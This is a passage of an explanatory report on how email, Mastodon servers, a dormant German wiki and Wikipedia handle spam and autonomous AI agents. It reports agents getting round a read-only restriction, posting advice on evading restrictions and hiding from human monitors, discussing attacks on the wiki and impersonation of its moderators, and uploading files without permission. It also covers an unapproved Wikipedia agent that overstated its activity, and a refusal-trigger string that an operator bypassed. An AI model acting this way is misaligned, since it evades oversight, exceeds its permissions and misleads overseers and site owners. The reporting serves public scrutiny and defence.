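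Agents that run outside a platform are harder to deal with as a group. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes an email from an agent called Kudzu, which said it ran on a laptop. Its creator had spent $147.17 on computing, and the agent had earned nothing. Blocking iLands would not have stopped that email, and there was no company like PawLogic to add an unsubscribe option for all such agents.

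### What the CAN-SPAM Act requires

The main US law on unsolicited sales email is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which covers messages whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The Act does not require the recipient's consent, and it has no minimum volume, so even one sales email has to comply. Kgomo explains that Spamhaus, which tracks spam, instead defines it as unsolicited bulk email, and that this definition is difficult to apply when each message is individually written and the recipient cannot see how many others were sent.

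Under the Act, a sales email must:

- have accurate sender information and an honest subject line
- make clear that it is an advertisement
- include a valid postal address
- explain how to opt out, by a method that works for at least 30 days after sending.

The sender then has ten business days to honour a request to stop.

Smith alleged on 10 September that iLands' approach did not comply with the Act. The Razzlo email partly supports him. It disclosed its purpose and that its author was an AI, but the text Jay published contains no postal address and does not explain how to opt out. The Act accepts either a link or a reply address, but the email must clearly explain that the recipient can use it to opt out. Razzlo's promise of "no follow-up spam" does not explain this. The link PawLogic added would address the opt-out rule but not the postal address rule. Emails that only asked Sebo about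 consciousness probably fall outside the Act.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so any liability would fall on PawLogic, the user or both. The Act applies to anyone who "initiates" a commercial message, which includes paying or inducing another person to send it. A user who told an agent to market a product would be more exposed to liability than one who only gave it a name and a personality. Codega inferred that Maltrix had probably given Valdris a marketing task.

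PawLogic might argue that it only carries its users' mail. The Act exempts "routine conveyance", meaning the automatic handling of a message, but only if another person identified the recipients or supplied their addresses. Tang made that defence harder when he told Berg that no human had chosen the target. PawLogic also benefits from the sales, since agents spend their earnings on its service. These arguments rest on the Act's wording, which a court might interpret differently for software that chooses its own recipients.

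Who counts as the sender also determines how far an opt-out extends. If PawLogic is the sender, one opt-out should cover every agent, but if each agent counted as a separate sender, someone could opt out of one agent's emails and still lawfully receive them from thousands of others.

The Act is enforced mainly by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Internet service providers harmed by the mail can also sue, but individual recipients cannot. Civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per email. The Act allows heavier penalties when someone uses automated means to register multiple email accounts and sends unlawful commercial mail from them, which would matter if a fleet moved to ordinary mailboxes.

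### The AI Village emails of December 2025

Agents that didn't need money had sent similar emails nine months earlier. Sage, a nonprofit, runs AI Village, a public experiment in which a group of agents work towards a shared goal. In December 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness. Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, received an AI-generated thank-you note on Christmas Day and was furious. The software developer Simon Willison traced the note to AI Village.

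emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* reports that the agents had access to a Google Workspace account and that nobody had told them to use email. They sent hundreds of appreciative messages to programmers and educators before complaints led them to change course, according to the project's own account, which *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment* quotes. They then began writing documentation about seeking consent.

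Thank-you notes that sell nothing are unlikely to count as commercial email, so the CAN-SPAM Act would have offered Pike little help. Technical limits would have worked better at AI Village than they would at iLands. AI Village started in April 2025 with four agents, and even with several times as many by December, a cap of one email a week per agent would have prevented most of the messages.

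## Mastodon: volunteer-run servers facing automated sign-ups

Mastodon is free software for running a social network. Like email and unlike X, the network has no single operator. Thousands of people and groups run the software on their own servers, each with its own rules, moderators and sign-up process. The servers exchange posts through a shared standard called ActivityPub, so a person with an account on one can follow and reply to people on the others. The organisation that develops the software, also called Mastodon, can change the default settings but cannot make server operators keep them.

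Volunteers do much of the moderating. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports them, surveyed more than 400 servers in 2026. Among those with more than ten accounts, 58% had entirely unpaid moderation teams, according to Hof's *Fediverse Report* (2026).

### Why the weakest server matters

When someone on server A follows an account on server B, B sends that account's new posts to A. B also sends a post to the server of anyone mentioned in it. A spammer who is refused an account on A can therefore register on B and write to A's members from there. A's administrator can block the account, limit how widely B's posts appear, or stop exchanging posts with B. Only B's administrator can close the account, and some servers keep running long after their administrators stop monitoring them.

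In 2023, spammers targeted the largest server, mastodon.social, where registrations jumped from about three a minute to 900, according to Krebs on Security (2023). By early 2024, they had turned to small and abandoned servers with open registration, according to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks*. The 2024 attack probably didn't need AI. It was the work of a group of Japanese youngsters who had quarrelled with another group, according to Sunny Garden (2024), a Mastodon server's newsletter.

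Mastodon responded by making closed registration the default and adding a feature that closes sign-ups on servers that appear unmanaged. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) says that feature probably softened a second attack later in the year. Administrators stopped almost all of the second attack within 48 hours, after tracing part of it to six unmonitored servers.

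### Checks that need no moderator

Open sign-up gives newcomers accounts immediately, so volunteers have to do all their moderation afterwards. Rate limits are less effective when spammers use many internet addresses. The 2023 spammers used more than 1,500, so even with a limit of five registrations an hour per address, they could have opened 125 accounts a minute on a single server.

An open server also attracts fake accounts that are hard for moderators to notice. Post-X Society's *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) describes a server that the Dutch group deliberately left open for two months, on the network Bluesky uses rather than Mastodon's. It drew 223 fake accounts, and the rate rose from about seven a week in early September to 53 a week in November. None of them posted anything, so moderators who waited for complaints about posts would have had none to act on. The accounts followed an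 average of 36 others each, to make those accounts look popular.

A CAPTCHA, or sign-up puzzle, shifts work from volunteers to newcomers, and some people with poor sight or hearing cannot complete it. Its effect depends on whether a person or a model solves it. If each puzzle took a person half a minute, 900 registrations a minute would occupy 450 people, but one person could open five accounts a day with less than three minutes' work. A model that solves the puzzles reliably removes most of the obstacle in both cases.

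IFTAS still recommends CAPTCHAs, but gives no figure for how many automated sign-ups they stop.

Administrators can also refuse disposable email addresses, which people can create in seconds and abandon after use. Eugen Rochko, then Mastodon's chief executive, recommended this during the 2024 attack. Volunteers have to keep the list of disposable email domains up to date, and the block also excludes newcomers who use a throwaway address for privacy. It is also less effective now that companies such as AgentMail sell lasting mailboxes to AI agents.

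### Written applications

Many servers ask newcomers to write a sentence or two about themselves, which a moderator reads before approving the account. Kyle Kingsbury helps run a server with about 600 members for gay and queer people interested in leather and kink. Only a handful of spammers had got past this check there in almost six years.

In July 2025, Kingsbury described an application that passed manual review (*The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*). A user called "mrfr" wrote plausibly about consent and leather gear, and Kingsbury approved the account. A few hours later, it posted an advertisement for a report on graphene batteries. Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, with text tailored to each one. In an application to a seven-member server for experimental art, "mrfr" claimed to love "unconventional digital spaces".

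Kingsbury strongly suspected that Market Research Future, or a contractor, was using a language model to assess each server and write the application. He phoned the company but had not heard back when he wrote. His main argument is that a person could have written the texts, but was unlikely to have taken such trouble over servers with so few readers. This is a persuasive argument that a model wrote the applications, but it doesn't establish that an agent ran the whole campaign unaided.

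These accounts were easy to connect because they shared a name and linked to one company. Moderators at another server rejected a similar application. Kingsbury expected later spammers to avoid such mistakes. When a reader suggested looking for typical signs of machine writing, he replied that his own post contained several. Stricter moderators would turn away real people, and on a server like his, someone wrongly rejected may lose a rare chance to meet others like them.

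The number of applications has also become a problem. Szell (2026), who helps run the server datasci.social, reported in August 2026 that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks, and blamed AI bots. Suppose a server normally receives ten applications a week and a moderator spends two minutes on each. A 1,000% increase would raise the weekly work from 20 minutes to three hours and 40 minutes. If all the extra applicants are bots, a moderator who rejects 95% of them still lets in five a week.

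The Japanese blogger Spiegel (2026), in *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか*, describes how unreviewed spam applications pile up in the queue and bury those from genuine newcomers. In the IFTAS survey, 27% of respondents said their work for their communities had brought them close to burnout in the previous year, and another 14% said they had burned out.

Even so, the administrator of The Wandering Shop, who posts as proprietor (2026), said that requiring approval for new accounts had spared the server a wave of sign-up spam in September 2026.

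### Invitations and fees

A server can choose to accept sign-ups only from people invited by an existing member. This takes moderators little time and suits a group of friends, but a newcomer who knows no members cannot join. Kingsbury considered the strictest version, in which a moderator meets each person face to face. He objected that it would exclude people who are closeted, isolated or living under repression, who may need the community most.

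Invitations can also let accounts bypass approval. An administrator told Zoé D. (*Roska Bridge*, 2026) that after one convincing account was approved, it was used to invite others. One mistake by a moderator can then admit many accounts, unless the administrator reserves invitations for members with a history on the server.

Charging for membership is less common. The software developer Tim Bray commented on Kingsbury's post that his server, CoSocial.ca, charges everyone $50 a year and that he knew of no spam business that could survive that fee. At that price, 2,500 accounts would cost $125,000. The fee also shuts out people who can't pay, or who don't want a payment linking them to the server.

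The Welsh server toot.wales charges only AI agents: $100 for an account and $10 for each email to its team. It also requires them to name a human owner. In September 2026, its administrator jaz (2026) published an email from an agent calling itself Arkady, which had already registered when it read the policy. The agent apologised, said it could not meet the terms and asked the team to delete the account.

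### A campaign that outgrew the suspensions

IFTAS began tracking a network of pro-Russian propaganda accounts on Mastodon in September 2025. By 23 October, IFTAS (2025) had found 553 accounts on 159 servers, and administrators had dealt with 395 of them. By 29 May 2026, IFTAS (2026) had counted more than 2,500 accounts on 180 servers, and administrators had suspended about 60% of the accounts.

Administrators had thus removed about 1,500 accounts, almost four times as many as in October, but the number still online had grown from 158 to about 1,000. The average number of accounts found per affected server rose from 3.5 to 14, so the campaign probably grew mostly on servers it had already reached.

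IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025) describes accounts that stayed silent after registration, sometimes for a week or more, and then posted in the server's main language. Many also used Brid.gy, a service that copies posts between networks, to reach Bluesky. Zoé D. found that the Bluesky copies often disappeared while the original Mastodon accounts kept posting. Zoé D. contacted ten Mastodon administrators, and two replied. One said that manual approval had drastically reduced the bots' activity, although the investigation still found about ten dormant fake accounts on that server.

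The posting was clearly automated. One account repeated an article from a Serbian-language propaganda site seven minutes after it appeared. Simple software can do that, and neither IFTAS nor Zoé D. shows that autonomous agents ran the accounts. IFTAS attributes the accounts to Portal Kombat, a Russian state-backed operation. Zoé D. considers a link to the same network probable but not formally proven.

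### Shared lists of blocked servers

Because so many of the remaining accounts were on neglected servers, IFTAS published a list of those servers for other administrators to block. It estimated that using the list would silence or suspend most of the accounts still online. A volunteer who adopts the list no longer has to find each account, but has to trust IFTAS's judgement. Blocking a whole server also cuts off its genuine members, who may lose contact with friends on other servers through no fault of their own.

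IFTAS told a reader that only about 5% of servers had blocked the known unmanaged sources. Waiting for wide agreement would have been slow. Another IFTAS service, described in January (IFTAS, 2026), tracked a domain only once at least 51% of the servers and lists it observed had blocked it.

In the survey, 60% of respondents wanted to delegate bot and spam defence to a common service. Mastodon 5.0, released on 2 December 2026, included an experimental feature that lets administrators subscribe to outside lists (Mastodon, 2026). They will be able to apply the entries automatically or review each one first. Automatic blocking saves more time, but it spreads a mistaken entry to every subscriber who uses it.

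In November 2026, the pro-Russian campaign moved its account creation to independent servers on Bluesky's network, according to IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026). The campaign opened a handful of accounts a day on each server, too few to trigger a rate limit. IFTAS does not say whether Mastodon's defences drove the operators away or Bluesky's audience attracted them.

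### The "Boom Protocol" registrations

In September 2026, Mastodon administrators faced bulk registrations connected to the name "BoomProtocolProbe". One administrator rejected dozens by hand, then set up a filter that blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours. That count does not show how many other attempts succeeded or whether the filter also blocked real people.

The registration method changed several times within days, and IFTAS warned in *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026) that each mitigation was "quickly overcome". It asked administrators to share details only in private, in case the operator was reading their posts. Secrecy made a working filter last longer, but it left out volunteers who had no contacts to ask and who probably needed help most.

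It is unknown who ran the accounts or whether AI agents were involved. IFTAS lists the case on its home page under "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation" but offers no evidence for the label. The rapid changes are equally consistent with an agent that tries something new after each refusal and with a person editing a script.

That September, Mastodon's engineers warned that a remedy might break sign-up from existing apps. In November, Mastodon (2026) announced a milder change, in which version 5.0 would phase out one way for apps to create accounts. It said this method had been "abused in recent attacks" but did not name Boom Protocol. Few apps had ever used the method, so the change should inconvenience few newcomers. But each administrator has to install the new version, and those who neglect their servers are the least likely to do so.

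### Accounts that were already inside

Sign-up checks cannot stop someone who takes over an existing account. IFTAS's *“share.google” Spam* (2026) reported that spammers did this on many Mastodon servers in October 2026, apparently with stolen passwords, and used the accounts to send malicious links to 30 or 40 people at a time. One administrator suspended hundreds of hijacked accounts in 48 hours, only two of them on the administrator's own server. Hof notes that moderators at another server, TechHub, could not simply ban the accounts in bulk, because they belonged to real members.

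## DseWiki: a dormant website taken over by OpenAI's agents

DseWiki is a German-language wiki written by programmers. Like the neglected Mastodon servers, it stayed open to the public after most of its users had left. It had received only about 20 edits in ten years when, between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing filled it with roughly 18,000 posts. The agents used the site to pass each other answers, not to advertise.

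Most of the evidence comes from *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and colleagues published on 4 September 2026. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. Accounts of the report give slightly different counts. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives about 18,000 posts and nearly 17,000 identified agent edits. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article that broke the story, gives more than 15,000 edits.

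### Six weeks on the wiki

The agents were taking a test of web research, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Each task seems to have had a time limit, so an answer left by one agent could save another a good deal of work. OpenAI had meant them to read websites without writing to them, but they found ways around that restriction. Willison gives these dates:

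| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a wiki practice page |
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents respond to the moderator's deletions by making backup pages |
| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
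| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

The wiki served as the agents' shared memory, since later agents could read a page after the agent that wrote it had run out of time on its task. Besides answers, the pages contained advice on evading OpenAI's restrictions and hiding from human monitors. Some posts discussed ways to attack the wiki itself and impersonate its moderators, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed that description.

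### Why deleting pages failed

At 13,000 edits a week, the agents made an edit every 47 seconds on average. A moderator who took ten seconds to undo each one would have needed 36 hours to undo a week's edits. Deleting a page removes every edit on it, so the cleanup may have taken less time, but the moderator also had to find the copies.

The moderator was deleting the pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June, one agent posted a warning about the deletions and named a backup page that the moderator would reach last. A less predictable order might have gained some time, though not much at that speed.

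Deleting pages also hinders agents using a site as a message board less than it hinders advertisers. An advertiser needs a page to stay up until enough people have seen it, but an agent can read a page and use the answer within moments, so a post deleted after an hour might already have served its purpose.

New agents might have come to the wiki even if it had been empty. Willison suggests that if OpenAI was training the agents during the test, successful use of the wiki could have taught the model to return to it, so later agents would have started out knowing where to look. He presents this only as a possibility and says OpenAI has not confirmed it.

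### Controls that suit a quiet website

Making the site read-only would have been the simplest effective measure. Visitors could still have read 25 years of pages, and anyone with a correction could have written to the moderator. The site received only two edits a year, so this would have inconvenienced very few people. Even if the moderator had done it only after the clean-up on 2 June, it would have come two weeks before the surge that produced most of the posts.

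But people who look after dormant sites seldom expect 13,000 edits, so they may not think to make this change. A host could make it automatically, for example on any wiki with fewer than ten edits in the past year, and let the owner reverse it. Mastodon applies the same principle when it automatically closes sign-ups on unmanaged servers.

Replacing the software would also have helped, and would probably have stopped this particular fleet. DseWiki ran on a program more than twenty years old, and the agents exploited a weakness in its design. But moving an old site to a new program is a lot of unpaid work for a handful of readers.

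Requiring accounts would have been less certain to work, and might have slowed the agents without keeping them all out. Registration adds steps at which an agent can fail, especially if the site checks an email address. However, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes another OpenAI model that tried to use disposable email accounts during a research task.

The effect of a cap on edits would have depended on whether it applied to each name or to the whole site. The agents used about 3,700 self-chosen names and averaged fewer than five posts per name over six weeks, so a limit of five edits a day for each name would have stopped very little. A limit of 20 a day for the whole site would have cut the 13,000 edits to 140, which a moderator could have removed in less than half an hour. On a busy wiki, however, agents could use up a site-wide limit each morning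 and lock out everyone else.

An alert for unusual activity would have been easy to set up and reliable. Nearly all the activity on DseWiki during those weeks came from agents, unlike on a large social network, so a message to the moderator after ten edits in a day would almost never have been a false alarm. During the surge, the message would have gone out within eight minutes. It would have helped most earlier, when the moderator took nine days to notice the first links. By mid-June, the moderator already knew about the problem but lacked a faster way to respond, which an alert would not have provided.

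### Blocking a whole cloud

ICTbusiness reports that about 98.5% of the identified edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that rents out computers. If DseWiki had blocked all edits from Azure and nothing else had changed, only about 250 would have got through, or roughly six a day, which one person could have deleted by hand.

Blocking Azure's addresses would have done DseWiki almost no harm, because few people edit a hobby site from a rented server, although some connect through a company network or privacy service that runs on one. DseWiki could also have blocked only edits, so that search engines and archives could still copy its pages. The same block would do more harm to a large site, because Azure's customers include many businesses and probably some operators of permitted bots. Blocking all of them because of one customer's conduct would be hard to justify if the site could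 instead limit edits from new accounts.

The agents might also have switched to other internet addresses. They had less freedom to switch than Mastodon's spammers because they ran on computers their operator had chosen, but the agents did discuss tools for hiding where a connection comes from. About 250 edits came from outside Azure, which is another reason for caution, although nobody has established how the agents made them.

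It would have been easier for the agents to move to another website. They also posted on other sites, so a block on DseWiki would have protected only that site, though its owner could reasonably have accepted that limit.

### Searching the web for traces

Von Arx and Byrd found the posts in late August, about two months after the posting stopped. The team had started looking for other agents on the open web after the intrusion at Hugging Face. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and its list included old wikis. They then used a script to explore each category.

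The moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The deletion had hidden the pages without destroying the evidence. A site owner who also erases the edit history makes it harder to find out who was responsible.

Several clues pointed to OpenAI. The editors worked faster than people could and concentrated on technical questions typical of AI tests. About half had names that suggested a connection with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". None of this was conclusive, since anyone can choose such a name and Azure has many customers. Visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI strengthened the case. The company acknowledged the incident on 5 September.

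Volunteers then extended the search. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. He belongs to the group Swarmchasers, which had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

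Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that one of the websites was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits. On simple text-sharing sites, researchers found more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. The agents also left traces on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which had recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single news page. Those requests left a publicly readable log of the agents' queries, which included one user's access key.

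These attributions are much less certain than the one for DseWiki. Axios notes that most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, that much of the activity lacked independent confirmation, and that nobody had traced most of the new sites to a company. OpenAI's statement mentioned "several internet sites", but the company had specifically acknowledged only the German wiki.

A search for phrases can also produce false matches. Suppose volunteers search 100,000 small websites, and agents have used 20 of them. A search that finds 14 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the rest would produce 24 hits, ten of them mistaken. Dates help to sort the hits, because a post from June cannot imitate a report published in September. Even the 14 correct hits could be too many for this fleet, since other agents may have used some of those sites, and too few for agents in general, since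 the search misses those that used different phrases.

Researchers also used the public logs to build a benchmark, described in *How good are slop-vestigators*, that measures how well AI models can repeat the investigation. They expect outside audits of AI companies to rely heavily on such models.

### What ended the activity

The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the wiki had visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses just before then. The Nightingale researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down.

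That is the most likely explanation, but the timing does not prove it, because the test may have finished. If OpenAI did intervene, the burst of edits on 1 and 2 July means that it either missed some agents or started others that could still write to the wiki. In its public statement, the company did not say what it had known or when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

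If OpenAI did stop the agents, it ended in a day a problem the moderator had been fighting for almost three weeks. The agents' operator had the most effective means of controlling them, and the site's owner had no access to it. The agents' names hinted at whom to contact, but a volunteer could easily have taken "OpenAIResearcher" for a spammer's joke.

DseWiki's moderator had caught the agents by 2 June, and OpenAI probably had by 22 June, but nobody told the public until September. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* quotes Seemant Sehgal, head of the security company BreachLock, as saying, incorrectly, that no monitoring caught the agents for three months. DseWiki was offline when SecurityWeek wrote about it, so its few remaining readers had lost access, at least for a time.

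### OpenAI's silence and its reply

Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before the report appeared. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion and would not have belonged in a report on it.

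The next day, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

Larsen, one of the report's co-authors, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately. Mowshowitz argued that AI companies should not be allowed to choose whether to disclose such events. Their case is strong from a website owner's point of view, because other owners could have searched their logs in June if they had known what to look for. Secrecy did not protect those owners, since the evidence was already public.

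OpenAI was right that the rules left a gap. Nolan reports that no US law required it to disclose the incident. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. OpenAI has also signed a code of practice that gives companies five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into either category.

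The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived. Such reports go to regulators, not the public, so even a prompt report would not have warned other websites. Benton writes in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, wanted the AI Office to carry out its own evaluations instead of relying on what companies report.

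### Deadlines that OpenAI set for itself

On 16 September, OpenAI published voluntary rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six other incidents. In two of those incidents, models had uploaded files to public hosting services without permission.

Any employee can now flag a suspected case, and safety staff assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases on the third track need larger investigations and take longer. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership.

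If a 12-day deadline had started on 22 June, OpenAI would have had to publish by about 8 July, eight weeks before the Nightingale report and 11 days before OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face intrusion. But the slower track, which has no short deadline, generally covers complex cases that involve third parties, and DseWiki was a third party. OpenAI could therefore have put the incident that prompted the rules on that track. It can also delay details for legal or security reasons, and nobody outside the company can overrule it.

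The rules also depend on OpenAI noticing what its agents do, because a disclosure deadline doesn't help a website if OpenAI doesn't know there is anything to disclose. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. According to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), the foundation found the activity itself, and OpenAI apparently learned of it from outside the company.

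## Wikipedia: approving bots in advance and blocking one that did not ask

Unlike DseWiki, the English-language Wikipedia has volunteers who review every new article and a rule that anyone who wants to run a bot must get permission first. In March 2026, an administrator blocked TomWikiAssist under that rule. TomWikiAssist was an autonomous agent that had been writing articles about AI safety without asking for permission.

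### How a bot gets permission

Wikipedia's bot policy covers programs that change pages without a person deciding on each edit. It treats them more strictly than people because they can edit far faster, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption. In the policy's 2024 wording, the procedure works like this:

1. The operator, who should be an editor in good standing with experience of similar work, creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" in its name. The bot's user page must identify the operator's own Wikipedia account.
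2. The operator files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do and how fast it will run. Approval covers only that task, and a completely new one usually needs another request.
3. Other editors comment. The operator has to show that the task is harmless and useful, and that editors agree with it.
4. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with technical skills, typically allows a short trial. The operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes.
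5. If the group approves the task, the account receives a "bot" flag, which relaxes some technical limits and hides its edits from the default list of recent changes.

An approved bot should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute. Any administrator can block an account that runs automated tasks without approval, and doesn't have to show that the edits were bad.

Honest operators have to wait some time for approval, because requests stay open for discussion and volunteers handle them. The group can approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial.

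Twenty edits a minute is still 28,800 a day, far more than anyone could check. Editors can tolerate that volume because the task is narrow. If a bot renames 50 categories correctly during its trial, it will probably rename the next thousand correctly too. A trial shows much less about an agent that picks its own subjects, because a sound article on one subject is weak evidence that the next will be sound. The policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections. The group would almost certainly have refused an agent that wrote whole articles.

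### Six days of editing at most

TomWikiAssist started editing in the first week of March, according to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia. It created several articles, including ones on Constitutional AI, Scalable Oversight and Long Bets, and edited others. On 6 March, volunteers reviewing new articles recognised its writing as machine-generated. It had therefore been active for at most six days by then, although Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes its later claim that it had "been editing for weeks". It also said it was editing "at scale", but press accounts mention only several new articles and some changes to existing pages.

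ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) reports that when an editor called SecretSpectre contacted the account, it immediately admitted to being an AI. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude through OpenClaw, then added a notice to its user page. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that it also admitted it had not applied for approval and said it had relied on a plausible reading of the rules. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

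A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page, where editors discuss its conduct. Within a week, Lebleu returned there to ask what the agent was for. The agent replied at length and named its supposed operator. After another dispute, it posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and asked uninvolved editors to file the complaint formally on its behalf. Administrators then blocked the agent from the talk page as well.

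After the block, the agent turned to its own blog. In *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), posted on 12 March, it called the block "fair" but objected to the questions about who was behind the agent. It also posted on Moltbook, the social network for agents. These posts are poor evidence of an agent deciding by itself to protest. Gizmodo reported that its operator, Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial software company, admitted he "might have suggested" it write about the experience.

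The bot policy is meant to prevent exchanges like the one on the talk page. Under it, operators should not use a bot's account to answer messages about the bot, because a person is supposed to be responsible for it. Here, volunteers spent time debating with a program that could keep replying indefinitely, while the one person who could switch it off stayed out of the discussion.

### The block came before the ban on AI text

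On 20 March, at least eight days after the block, Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline prohibiting "the use of LLMs [large language models] to generate or rewrite article content". Its two exceptions allow editors to use a model to copy-edit their own writing or to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*).

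A narrower guideline, adopted on 24 November 2025, was in force while TomWikiAssist was editing. It said editors should not use language models to create new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Wikipedian points out that the agent's articles broke this guideline too, but Lebleu based the block on the bot policy.

Some reports suggest that the block led to the ban. ForkLog, for example, connects the two with the words "as a result" and dates the ban to the end of March. The confusion is understandable, because Lebleu both blocked the agent and proposed the new guideline. Lebleu also told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that the guideline was meant to deal with both people and agents. But editors had been arguing about AI text since long before the agent appeared, and Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*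 describes the agent as arriving in the middle of that debate.

Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, gives the vote as 40 to 2, which is consistent with Adair's description of overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. A separate discussion about protecting Wikipedia from agents began in mid-February and had drawn more than 36 participants and 140 comments when The Wikipedian described it.

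The guideline and the bot policy cover different conduct. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into an article breaks the guideline but isn't running a bot. An agent that sorts pages into categories may write no article text, but it still needs approval. An agent that writes articles would break the guideline, and it couldn't get approval either, because the approvals group can approve only tasks that editors support.

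Enforcing the guideline is harder than enforcing the bot policy. Without an admission, editors have to judge by writing style, which can cast suspicion on real people, as on Mastodon. Judging is harder still because the guideline permits copy-editing with AI, and a copy-edited paragraph can contain the same phrases as a generated one.

### A text string that makes Claude refuse

Editors also tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters on its talk page. Anthropic provides the string so that developers can test how their software behaves when Claude refuses to continue. Claude refuses whenever the string appears in the text it is given, whatever else the text contains. An agent passes the pages it reads to its model, so posting the string on a talk page can interrupt the agent.

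The Wikipedian reports that the agent stopped writing after the first attempt, shortly before the block, but that a second attempt about a week later had no effect. An editor then found evidence in the public record of the agent's code that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Gizmodo says only that the string didn't work, and the agent's own post says the same. The agent's silence after the first attempt is weak evidence of whether the string worked, because an agent can also stop writing when its program isn't running.

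Even if the string worked once, it could not be a dependable control. It is specific to Claude, so an agent built on another company's model would not be expected to react. It also depends on the operator not changing the agent's program, which the operator can do at any time. The block had neither weakness, because Wikipedia's own software enforces it whatever model the agent uses.

The string can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A Claude-based assistant might refuse to summarise the same talk page for someone, and a permitted bot that used Claude to read the page could fail for the same reason.

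### Sourced articles and unpaid checking

Jacobs thought "there was a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia" and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it, Gizmodo reports. He did not object to the block in principle, but thought the editors overreacted, especially with the string and their attempts to find out who he was. "I was surprised how upset some people got," he says in an interview quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026).

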